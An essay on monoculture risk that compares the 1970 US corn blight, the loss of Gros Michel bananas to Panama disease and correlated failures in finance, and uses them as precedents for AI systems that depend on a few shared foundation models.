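# Monoculture Failures in Crops, Software and Finance as Precedents for AI

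## What makes many separate systems fail at once?

In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with one crop, often a single variety. Writers on computing, finance and AI have borrowed the word for any group of things, such as plants, computers, funds or AI systems, that are alike in a way that matters for failure. For example, ten thousand office computers running the same version of an operating system are a monoculture, even if they differ in other ways.

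Monocultures are risky because one shared cause can make several units fail at once when people expected them to fail separately. This is called common-mode failure. A hospital may install two backup generators, but if both draw on one fuel tank, water in the tank stops both. The tank is a shared component, which is a part, trait, method or input that otherwise different units have in common. Shared components are easy to overlook because many are not objects. Two banks that estimate their losses with the same formula share a component, and so do two wheat varieties that rely on the same gene for resistance to rust.

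In AI, the usual candidate for the shared component is the foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. One such model might underlie a bank's chat assistant, a clinic's note-taking tool and a programmer's coding agent. They observed that nearly all the leading language-processing systems were already adaptations of a handful of models, and warned that every adaptation inherits the defects of the model it is built on.

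### Why independence matters

Suppose a bank runs each large payment through three fraud checks, and each check misses 10% of frauds. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same fraud with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as gaps in a list of suspect accounts that all three use. The shared cause makes all three checks miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of frauds. Each check also independently misses 8%, and those misses coincide on 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%, of frauds. In total, all three checks miss roughly 2% of frauds, about 20 times the rate for fully independent checks.

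More checks do not help much, because they act only on the second, tiny term.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Improving each check separately barely lowers the rate at which all three miss the same case. Halving the misses unique to each check, from 8% to 4%, leaves that rate at about 2%, while fixing half the gaps in the shared list brings it close to 1%. An auditor who examined the checks one at a time would have no reason to prioritize the list, since each check has the same 10% miss rate whether or not the others miss the same cases.

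Statisticians speak here of correlated errors: two systems err on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for a population of N traders. They look at the part of each trader's behaviour that does not push the price toward its true value. If that part has variance σ² for every trader, and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, then the variance of the average over all traders is

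(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor on the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, that floor is a fifth of a single trader's variance, so a thousand traders taken together are no steadier than five who err independently.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that the average loss in the worst cases has a similar floor when all the AI agents in a fleet run on one foundation model. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and they stress that the numbers in their examples are illustrative. The height of the floor for any real fleet is an open question.

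### When uniformity becomes vulnerability

The arithmetic assumes that a shared cause exists and does harm. *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a US National Research Council review that returned to questions raised by the 1970 corn blight, describes when this is true of crops. It calls a crop genetically vulnerable when its genes make it uniformly susceptible to a pest, disease or environmental hazard. The danger increases with how uniform the crop is in the trait that controls susceptibility and how widely farmers plant it. For pests and diseases, it also depends on how easily they spread and whether the environment favours their multiplication.

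These conditions are worth distinguishing because one can be absent for a long time. A new strain of a soil-borne fungus may stay in a single field for decades, even if the surrounding farms grow uniform crops, while wind-borne mildews soon overcome resistance that depends on a single gene. Climate can also hide a weakness. Breeders who select plants in a dry place often produce varieties with poor resistance to fungi, and nobody notices until farmers grow them somewhere wetter.

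The Council argues that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable. Farmers, processors and shoppers want crops to be alike in many ways, and most of these shared traits do not help a pathogen. Genetic variety does not guarantee safety either. The American chestnut was genetically diverse, but a fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility to that fungus. The Council describes such cases as unusual. More commonly, farmers plant large areas, season after season, with closely related varieties that depend on the same resistance gene.

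Counting varieties is a poor test of whether a crop could fail all at once, because varieties with different names can be closely related. Seed companies may sell near-identical plants under different names, and the pedigrees of some 400 American winter wheats led back to 74 ancestors. The risk depends on whether the plants share a trait that would make them vulnerable to an attack, and this is often unknown until the attack comes. The Council notes that even modern genetic methods, which can measure how similar two varieties are, cannot predict how they will fare against an unknown disease.

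General similarity can still serve as a warning. In the 1970s a researcher named Adams compared American dry beans on 36 chemical and agronomic traits, then used the acreage of each variety to calculate how homogeneous each state's crop was. Adams assumed that a pathogen would adapt faster to a more homogeneous crop. By this measure, pinto beans were the class at highest risk, and Colorado and Wyoming were the most exposed states. Within five growing seasons a rust epidemic struck the pinto fields there, cutting yields by 25 to 50% in 1981 and 1982. Most growers had kept planting the susceptible varieties until the epidemic. The Council presents this forecast as a unique example, and one success doesn't show how often such an index would raise a false alarm.

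The distinction between uniformity and vulnerability also holds outside farming. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market for a single asset, in which language models traded alongside "noise" traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models rose, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value. In a further experiment, they gave every model the same false commentary in each round, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Agreement among the models helped keep prices accurate when their shared information was good, but made the errors larger when it was false. This was a small test, with three runs per condition, in a market much simpler than a real one.

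### Four routes to joint failure

Systems that have something in common can fail together in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Ross and colleagues summarise the three usually distinguished in finance: many institutions may be exposed to the same shock, distress may spread between institutions, or crowded positions may build up and then unwind abruptly. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fourth, in which an adversary is drawn to whatever many systems have in common.

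The simplest cause is a shared flaw that meets an outside shock. A late frost falls on a region where every field carries the same frost-tender variety, or a software company sends out a faulty update and every customer's machines stop. The systems do not have to be in contact with one another. Uniformity affects how much is lost, but not how likely the shock is. The frost would have come on the same night even if the fields had held twenty varieties.

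Many systems that share a weakness can fail at once when something that gains from the weakness adapts to find it, such as a pathogen, a malware author or a rival trader. In a monoculture, as the National Research Council points out, a pest has only one genotype to overcome. What plant breeders call a "breakdown of resistance" happens when selection favours a new strain of the pathogen that gets past the plant's resistance, which still works against the old strain. A long record without disease is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than a long record without frost damage, because each year of wide planting would also give a successful mutant plenty to feed on. Human attackers can identify a widely shared weakness by reasoning. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents on a shared model while the cost of the attack stays fixed, adding agents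 raises the fleet's minimum losses.

Contagion is the spread of failure from unit to unit. How far it spreads depends mainly on the average number of further units that each failed unit brings down. If that number is 0.5, one initial failure leads on average to two failures in total, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and above 1 the outbreak can spread through the whole population. Contagion can spread between different kinds of units. A bank that defaults, for example, can ruin a creditor in another business. But it spreads more easily between similar units, because whatever got into the first will probably get into the next. Barriers between groups of units can stop an outbreak, but they don't help against an outside shock, which hits all the groups at once.

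Losses can also feed back through a shared market. If a fund borrows nine dollars for every dollar of its own and invests all ten, a 5% fall in prices costs it half a dollar, which is half its capital. To restore its old ratio of debt to capital, it must sell nearly half of its holdings. Those sales push prices down further, so every other fund with similar holdings takes a loss and may have to sell in turn. This rapid selling is called an unwind. The first sale may have had an innocent reason, and losses can spread through falling prices to funds with similar holdings even if no fund has made a technical error or owes anything to the others.

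AI agents can also move together without sharing a market or a model. Nagaraj and Lee show that this happens when agents defer to one another more under stress. Replacing one supplier with several, the standard remedy for a monoculture, does not address this problem.

Actual disasters tend to combine these routes to failure. A computer worm's author exploits a flaw that many machines share, and the worm then spreads by contagion as each infected machine attacks others. A crop epidemic has a similar structure, with weather as an outside influence on how far it spreads.

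### Why people apply these cases to AI

The comparison with farming spread first to computer security and then to AI. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) trace it from crops to software and then to the screening of borrowers and job applicants. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

Many AI applications could fail at once because they depend on a few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw accidentally introduced by one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. As a counterpoint, it says that each provider maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways. The concentration will not easily go away, because its cause is economic.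 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes it largely to the cost of development, which could run to hundreds of millions of dollars for one leading model. The report also names finance and healthcare among the sectors that a fault in a widely used model could disrupt.

Systems from different suppliers could also fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers train their models on much of the same data, which could give rival products the same biases and security weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that agents at competing firms might converge on similar strategies without collusion, and that many critical functions depend on the same few cloud companies.

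Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that a monoculture can do harm even if no system fails. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a common algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list that contains the same mistakes, when its own evaluator might have found someone better. Under fairly mild conditions on how the rankings err, at some level of accuracy each firm does best to adopt the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two hires are worse overall than if both firms had kept their own evaluators.

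Systems with a common component may not behave alike, though the argument so far assumes they do. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing training data or a foundation model leads different decision-makers to fail the same individuals. In experiments with the vision model CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, sharing a foundation model did not always make the outcomes more alike, which surprised them.

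## Why was most of the US corn crop open to one fungus in 1970?

In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed roughly 15% of the US corn crop. Seed companies had bred one genetic component into most of the country's corn because it made seed cheaper to produce, but it also made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus.

### Seed without detasseling

Corn Belt farmers had grown hybrid corn since the 1930s. A seed company makes a hybrid by crossing two inbred lines, and the offspring yield more than either parent. But a corn plant can also pollinate itself, because it sheds pollen from a tassel at the top and bears its kernels on ears lower down. To prevent this, the company plants both lines in one field and pulls the tassels off one line, the female parent, before they shed pollen, so that the other line pollinates it.

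High school students used to walk the rows and detassel the corn by hand, which was slow work, according to *Maternal Effects*, a teaching page from North Dakota State University. Jones and Mangelsdorf recalled in *The Production of Hybrid Corn Seed Without Detasseling* that, in the industry's early years, the labour and expense looked like a serious obstacle to producing seed on a large scale.

Their solution was a female parent that made no working pollen. Breeders had found a Texas variety of corn with this defect, which lay in its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. The cytoplasm contains mitochondria, which carry a few genes of their own. Plants inherit mitochondria through the egg, not the pollen, so all the offspring of a sterile mother receive the trait. A female line with "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm", or T cytoplasm, needed no detasseling. Farmers' fields needed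 pollen to produce kernels, so the male parent supplied a nuclear gene that restored fertility in the hybrid. Other sterile cytoplasms existed, but Shike explains in *When the Corn Died* that companies preferred the Texas type because it did not break down in hot weather.

Breeders could put almost any inbred line into T cytoplasm. They pollinated a sterile plant with the line they wanted, pollinated the offspring with the same line, and repeated the process. Each cross halved the remaining share of the sterile plant's nuclear genes, so less than 1% was left after seven crosses. The cytoplasm, including its mitochondria, stayed the same. Two companies could therefore sell hybrids with quite different nuclear genes but the same mitochondria.

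By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn had T cytoplasm, according to *The Corn Blight Problem*, Bauer's Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons. Other estimates are as low as 80%. The nuclear genes were not very diverse either. The National Research Council found that hybrids made from six inbred lines covered at least 71% of corn land in 1969. Still, the nuclear genes did vary, and breeders watched that variation. In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, said that the many inbred lines in use made the hybrids genetically variable, while their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform" (quoted in Shike).

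### One gene, two effects

The gene that causes the sterility, *T-urf13*, arose by accident through recombination. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a hybrid of pieces from two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, most of its sequence comes from DNA that does not normally code for protein. Its protein, URF13, sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria.

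URF13 is present throughout the plant, but in healthy corn it visibly damages only the anthers, the parts of the tassel that make pollen. *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (1999) links the sterility to the early breakdown of a layer of cells that feeds the developing pollen. These cells are rich in mitochondria. Researchers still don't know exactly how URF13 causes the breakdown.

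The fungus, called *Helminthosporium maydis* in older literature and *Cochliobolus heterostrophus* in newer, had long been a minor pest in the United States in a form now known as race O. The new strain, race T, makes a poison called T-toxin. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* describes how the protein URF13 forms pores in the inner mitochondrial membrane when certain molecules bind to it. T-toxin is one such molecule. A mitochondrion needs a voltage across that membrane to make energy for the cell, and the pores let the voltage drain away. The cell dies, and the fungus feeds on the dead tissue. Corn with normal cytoplasm has no URF13, so the toxin has nothing to bind to.

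Race T carries about 1.2 million base pairs of DNA that race O lacks, including the genes for making the toxin. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* attributes all of race T's extra virulence to this DNA. Race O normally attacks only leaves, but race T also infects husks, stalks, ears and cobs, according to Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019).

Laboratory work suggests that breeders would have found it hard to remove the weakness and keep the sterility. When researchers grew new plants from cultured T-cytoplasm tissue, some of the plants had regained fertility, and these had also lost their sensitivity to the toxin. *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* links both changes to one tiny alteration in the DNA of the gene that had made the seed cheap and the plants susceptible.

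### From the Philippines to Minnesota

The first sign of trouble came in 1957, when two plant breeders in the Philippines noticed that the fungus was badly damaging some of their hybrids, whose American parent lines had T cytoplasm. They published reports in 1962 and 1965, according to *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 1985), a chapter from a critical book on agricultural genetics. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race in the Philippines to 1961. Nobody has shown that the American outbreak descended from the Philippine one, and Bauer calls the origin of race T unknown.

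An unexplained ear rot appeared on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa in the summer of 1968. It reappeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969, and that September Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois cornfield. By then the seed for the 1970 crop was in storage.

The blight drew public notice near Belle Glade in southern Florida in February 1970. In May it became heavy in southern Alabama and Mississippi, and by mid-June it covered all of Florida and had reached coastal Texas. Winds carried the spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, then into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. By late August the disease was in Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

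The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, or about twelve between the start of May and the end of August. In warm, wet weather it could kill a stand of corn in ten days. Corn Belt farmers had planted before the disease came near, and they could do little by the time they saw it. Heistad (1984) interviewed Phil Specht, an Iowa farmer, for the radio report *Crop seeds, part 1*. Specht learned of the blight one Sunday in August, when a neighbour drove up and told him the corn was dying. The two toured the township and found blight in field after field.

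Doyle writes that the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest on August 1. On August 17, after newspapers reported the blight in Iowa, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged 193 million bushels of corn, breaking a 122-year-old record.

The epidemic needed more than a uniform crop. Bauer argues that it required a susceptible plant, a virulent fungus and favourable weather, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. The 1971 season gave some support to this view. The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970, and much of the crop still had T cytoplasm because resistant seed was scarce. But a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the disease back, and the national yield was the highest on record.

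### How much corn was lost?

On July 1, 1970, government forecasters expected a yield of 83.1 bushels an acre. In December they put the actual yield at 71.7 bushels, about 14% lower. Total production was about 700 million bushels below the original forecast of 4.8 billion.

Blight did not cause all of the gap between forecast and harvest. Bauer warns that its share is difficult to estimate because some areas also suffered severe drought. The dry weather also slowed the fungus in the western Corn Belt. In some northern states, a good season brought yields above normal, which would have hidden part of the damage in the national average. The gap could therefore overstate or understate the loss from disease.

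Published estimates of the loss vary. TIME's *The Farm Plague* gave a loss of 10% in 1971, and Shike gives 25%. Doyle gives both 15% and 1.02 billion bushels, though 1.02 billion bushels would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop. Most scientific accounts give about 15%, which later researchers credit to Ullstrup's *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970-1971* (1972). The loss was worth about $1 billion at the time.

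Some people doubt that the episode deserves its fame. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post on crop diversity, responds to a reader who once showed crop researchers about 70 years of US corn yields with the dates removed. None of them could pick out the blight year. Once the long upward trend is removed, yields do dip in 1970, but less than in the drought of 1988 or the floods of 1993. The post still defends the usual account, arguing that the weather in 1970 was fine and so cannot explain the fall. That goes too far, given the drought Bauer describes. Darrel Good, an agricultural economist the blogger consulted, was fairly sure that blight had reduced the yield but thought its effect was hard to separate from the weather's.

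The damage was also more uneven than national averages show. Some southern states lost more than half their corn. Terry Williams, then a new researcher at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, told Shike that badly drained fields and river bottoms often yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre. Shoppers noticed little, because surpluses from earlier years and other grains filled the gap. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, thought the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. The consequences in the United States stayed small because of the country's stocks and wealth, which were unrelated to how the corn was bred.

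### Should the breeders have known?

The official inquiry, the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made corn plants "as alike as identical twins". Textbooks and later articles often presented this as negligence. A group of Iowa farmers sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action. Separate suits followed, and some farmers received settlements of their court costs, but the litigation left open what the companies had known.

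Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, reject the charge of a grievous error and call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient for farmers. The choice between these accounts depends on what people had reason to believe before 1970, and the evidence on that is mixed.

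In 1963 Hooker and colleagues followed up on the Philippine reports by taking the same inbred lines that had suffered there, in both normal and T cytoplasm, and exposing them to the fungus in Illinois. They found no difference and did not publish the result. Donald Duvick of Pioneer wrote in 1965 that nobody had seen such a difference in the United States, and suggested that the Philippine climate had made weakened plants look susceptible. Both conclusions were reasonable on the evidence, but the Illinois test could not have detected the danger because it did not include race T. Without that race's toxin, T-cytoplasm corn is about as healthy as any other, so the experiment could show only that the crop was safe from the strains tested.

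In nearly every plant disease that scientists had studied, genes in the nucleus determined whether a plant was resistant. Hooker argued in 1971 that breeders therefore had no reason to think uniform cytoplasm would be a problem. Even specialists in the dangers of uniformity thought corn was relatively safe. Browning (1969) introduced *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops*, a volume of warnings about how Corn Belt farmers were narrowing their crops, but described corn as "notably free" of widespread epidemics. The volume came out in December 1969, two months before the blight appeared in Florida.

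Browning (1974) later took a harsher view, arguing in *Diversity* that scientists might have avoided the epidemic had they learned from oats. In 1942 breeders released new oat varieties, descended from the variety Victoria, that resisted the disease crown rust. These soon covered 98% of Iowa's oat land. A previously unknown fungus then attacked them with a toxin that harmed only plants carrying a particular gene. Condon and colleagues report that this is presumed to be the same gene that gave the rust resistance. The precedent was a good argument against relying so heavily on any one gene, but it didn't show that T cytoplasm in particular was dangerous. The oat gene was also in the nucleus, where breeders already expected to find genes for disease.

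Seed producers had evidence before 1970 that T cytoplasm made corn susceptible to another disease, yellow leaf blight. In 1968 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, was investigating the blight in seed fields and noticed that the female rows, which had T cytoplasm, were badly diseased while the male rows beside them were nearly healthy. Worf and Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and found that the T versions were susceptible and the others resistant. In UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), Worf recounts that seed producers heard this at a meeting that autumn, along with advice to return to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites, and that the chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade objected angrily.

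Worf wrote this account in 2020, half a century later and after events had proved the advice right, so he may remember the meeting as more prescient than it was. The advice also concerned a different fungus and only some fields, and no one at the meeting could have known about race T. But the experiment disproved the assumption that cytoplasm did not matter for disease, and did so early enough to be useful. Companies grew the seed for 1970 in the summer of 1969. Hooker's discovery that September came too late to change it, but a warning in the autumn of 1968 left a winter to plan for detasseling in at least part of the seed fields. Doyle reports that one company, Funk Brothers, had noticed as early as 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and milder blights, and had returned to producing an older kind.

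Balint-Kurti and Pataky therefore have the better case for most of the 1960s, when breeders had checked the one specific warning and found nothing, but their case is weaker for the last two years. It also explains the hidden defect better than the scale of the damage. Nobody could have predicted that a fungus would acquire a toxin that binds to URF13, but anyone in the trade could see that most of the crop was coming to depend on one cytoplasm. Each company had a sound reason to adopt the cheaper method, and no single company's decision put 85% of the nation's corn at risk.

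## Why did the banana trade lose Gros Michel, and is its replacement any safer?

Panama disease, a fungal wilt of bananas, was much slower than the corn blight. Growers in Central America first saw it in 1890, and it took about seventy years to force exporters to give up Gros Michel, the one variety they sold. They replaced it with Cavendish bananas, a group of closely related clones. These resisted the strain of the fungus then in American soils, but a different strain now kills them.

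### A crop of clones

Edible bananas are seedless, so growers plant pieces of the underground stem or the shoots that sprout from it, and each new plant is a genetic copy of its parent. Since the early 1970s, laboratories have also been able to mass-produce identical plantlets from tissue (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015, *Worse Comes to Worst*). Apart from rare mutations, a plantation of one banana clone lacks even the variety in nuclear genes that American corn still had in 1970.

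Soluri (2008), in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação*, writes that a French botanist named Pouyat found Gros Michel in Martinique in 1830 and took a specimen to Jamaica. The banana suited exporters well because its thick skin and compact bunches withstood sea voyages. Ploetz (2005), in *Panama Disease*, writes that companies could ship whole bunches without packaging and that the fruit stayed on the stalk until a shopkeeper sold it. American shoppers came to judge other bananas by Gros Michel's flavour and colour. By 1926 the United Fruit Company, one of three American firms that dominated the trade, had 70,000 hectares of bananas. Soluri writes that virtually every hectare held only Gros Michel clones and weeds.

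### A fungus that stays in the soil

*Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Dita, Barquero and colleagues, 2018) describes how the fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* infects and kills banana plants. Its spores lie dormant in the soil and germinate when they touch a root or are exposed to chemicals that roots release. The fungus enters through the fine feeder roots and grows into the xylem, the vessels that carry water up the plant. Fungal threads and gum then block these vessels. The oldest leaves turn yellow first, and eventually the whole plant wilts and dies. Banana plants grow new shoots from the same base, and a dying plant infects these shoots through the vessels that connect them.

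The land stays infected after the plant dies. The fungus starts making thick-walled spores before a grower can see anything wrong, and these spores can survive in soil for more than 20 years. *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4* (Dale, James and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of more than 40 years. Some weeds can also carry the fungus without showing symptoms.

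The fungus hardly moves through soil by itself. According to Soluri, planting stock, irrigation and drainage water, pack animals and migrating workers carried it between plantations. Planting stock was especially risky because an infected shoot can look healthy. Joseph Bancroft recognised this in the first report of the disease, from Australia in 1876, and advised growers to examine the inside of shoots before planting them. A company that stocked a new farm with shoots from an old one could bring the disease with them.

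### Why companies moved instead of changing the banana

The disease spread through Costa Rica and Suriname in the 1910s, Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s, and Jamaica in the 1930s. Ploetz reports that growers lost 30,000 hectares in Honduras's Ulua Valley alone between 1940 and 1960. Within a decade, operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica were complete losses. Ploetz puts the total cost by 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 prices. That figure excludes unemployment, abandoned villages and the income companies would have earned from the lost land.

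Companies first looked for a cure. They tried quarantines and destroyed sick plants, mostly without success. In 1916 United Fruit hired Samuel Prescott of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study soils in five countries. He found no link between soil type and disease, and no chemical that worked on a large scale. In 1923 a company scientist reported that twenty years of the usual control methods had failed.

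While suitable forest remained, however, a company could abandon an infested farm and clear another. Ploetz notes that the trade stayed highly profitable for decades. Other people bore much of the hardship of these moves. Soluri's book *Banana Cultures* describes how residents of the abandoned districts had to find new ways to make a living, and squatters also risked eviction.

Resistant bananas already existed. In 1910 an American researcher in Cuba recommended a Cavendish variety that growers were already selling in Asia, Hawaii and the Canary Islands. That year United Fruit supplied a Cavendish type called Congo to the Dutch government of Suriname. After a modest quantity had reached the United States, the company told the government that Congo was unmarketable because it spoiled quickly and ripened unevenly. Exporters tried another Cavendish type, Lacatan, in the 1920s with no more success.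 In 1927, after squatters had occupied a diseased plantation abandoned by the Standard Fruit Company, 108 people who wanted to grow Lacatan petitioned the president of Honduras. They offered to sell the crop to Standard Fruit if it could find a market.

Breeding a better substitute was difficult too. The first banana-breeding programme began in Trinidad in 1922. Ploetz explains in the second part of the review that Cavendish was sterile and that fertile parents often produced so few seeds that breeders had to pollinate thousands of bunches. In 1928 the Trinidad programme released a hybrid called Golden Beauty as a resistant replacement for Gros Michel. It later succumbed to the fungus in Honduras because the breeders had not allowed for differences between strains.

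### The switch to Cavendish

By the 1950s the companies were running out of land because most first-class banana soils carried the fungus and uninfested forest was becoming rare. The replacement plants came from existing collections. Ordonez and colleagues write that botanical gardens in the United Kingdom had kept Cavendish bananas as interesting specimens, and that United Fruit had others in a collection in Honduras. An alternative was therefore already available when Gros Michel failed, but the companies had to change how they handled fruit before they could use it.

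Cavendish needed much gentler handling than Gros Michel. On a modern plantation, workers send the bunches along overhead cableways to a packing plant and cut them into smaller clusters. They wash off the latex, which would spoil the fruit's appearance, then spray the clusters with fungicide and box them. The fruit usually leaves port within 48 hours of harvest. Standard Fruit began shipping Cavendish in cardboard boxes in 1957, according to the history website Visualizing the Americas. Soluri, quoted on the same site, writes that boxes carried virtually all US-bound bananas within ten years.

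Better handling probably helps explain why Cavendish bananas, which failed commercially in 1910, succeeded half a century later. The lack of disease-free land also gave companies a reason to pay for that handling. Soluri attributes the early failures to American shoppers' attachment to Gros Michel, but shoppers accepted Cavendish once the companies committed to it.

The companies replaced Gros Michel with a type that was nearly as uniform. They also lost interest in the disease. Ploetz describes a dramatic reduction in research on it, and Dita and colleagues say that it practically stopped in most countries.

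### Tropical Race 4

Scientists had reasons to think Cavendish was safe. It had grown for decades in soils where Gros Michel had died. It did catch Panama disease in the Canary Islands, South Africa and subtropical Australia, but scientists attributed this to cold winters, which weaken the plant. When the disease appeared in Cavendish in Taiwan in the late 1960s, they classed that outbreak as another subtropical case.

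In the early 1990s new Cavendish plantations began to die in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia, which have no cold season. A distinct strain of the fungus, now called Tropical Race 4 or TR4, was killing them, and researchers later traced the Taiwanese outbreak to it as well. Earlier confidence in Cavendish rested on decades of healthy plants in Central America, but these showed resistance only to the strains in the soil there, which did not include TR4. The 1963 test of T-cytoplasm corn in Illinois had the same weakness. Growers cannot go back to Gros Michel, because TR4 kills it too.

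Ordonez and colleagues compared the DNA of samples of the TR4 fungus from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines. The samples differed at only about 0.01% of positions, so the fungus was at least as uniform as the crop it was killing. They concluded that a single clone had spread between these countries.

TR4 had reached northern Australia by 1997 and the Philippines by the early 2000s. In 2013 scientists confirmed it in Jordan and Mozambique, and it reached South America in 2019, according to *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish* (Gutiérrez, 2026). The area it has affected is uncertain. In 2015 Ordonez and colleagues estimated up to about 100,000 hectares, while in 2018 Dita and colleagues wrote of hundreds of thousands.

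Ecuador, the largest banana exporter, reported a suspected outbreak of Tropical race 4 (TR4) in September 2025 on a seven-hectare farm in the southern province of El Oro. Laboratory tests confirmed it that December. The government then declared the outbreak contained and the rest of the country free of the disease, according to EPPO's *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026), a notice from the European and Mediterranean plant-protection organisation. On July 14, 2026, the national plant-health agency confirmed a second outbreak on a property bordering the first (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, 2026).

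In September 2026 these were still Ecuador's only two confirmed outbreaks, according to the local newspaper Diario Correo. Containment may have slowed the disease but did not keep it out of the neighbouring farm. The newspaper warned that El Niño floods could wash infected soil into canals and farms downstream. Panama had not found TR4 by July 2026 but was rehearsing its response, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026). In Asia the strain is still reaching new countries. EPPO's *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense tropical race 4* (2026) recorded it in Nepal, and two months later EPPO reported it in Bangladesh.

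### Are there resistant bananas now?

Growers have several partly resistant bananas, but none has yet replaced Cavendish in the export trade. In Taiwan, researchers selected Cavendish variants that survive better than ordinary plants. Even the best of these lose 5 to 15% of their plants in each crop cycle. Taiwanese farmers can accept this because they replant every year, but growers elsewhere take several crops from one planting. At a steady loss of 10% per cycle, about 41% of the plants would be lost after five cycles. In an Australian trial, Dale and colleagues found one of these variants about as susceptible as ordinary Cavendish.

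China has a newer variety, Zhongre No. 1. *FAO Scientists Warn Banana Disease TR4 Remains Major Threat To Plantations Worldwide* (Paramasivam, 2026) reports that Matheus Lima of the UN-backed World Banana Forum calls it an important step but warns that it is not immune to TR4. Infected plants can still spread the fungus, so a farm that copes well with the disease could endanger its neighbours.

Genetic modification has given stronger results in a small test. Dale and colleagues planted modified Cavendish on an Australian plantation where TR4 had already devastated the crop, and buried pieces of infected stem between the plants. After three years, between 67% and 100% of the plants in each unmodified variety were infected or dead. Two modified lines, totalling 17 plants, showed no disease. One carried a gene from a resistant wild banana and the other a gene from a nematode worm. A quarantine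 order for another disease ended the planned five-year trial early. The researchers also found that ordinary Cavendish has its own, much less active versions of the wild banana gene, so gene editing might produce resistance without adding foreign DNA.

Conventional breeding has advanced too. In 2024 Yelloway, a joint venture of the banana company Chiquita, announced a TR4-resistant prototype, Yelloway One. In November 2026 it announced Yellowdish, a fertile version of Cavendish that breeders can cross with resistant plants. Peter Stedman, Chiquita's sustainability director, told Gutiérrez that consumers would probably reject a resistant banana that did not taste or look like Cavendish. Shoppers' expectations still limit the choice of variety, as they did in the 1920s. A successful new clone could also become as dominant as the old one.

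### Where popular accounts go wrong

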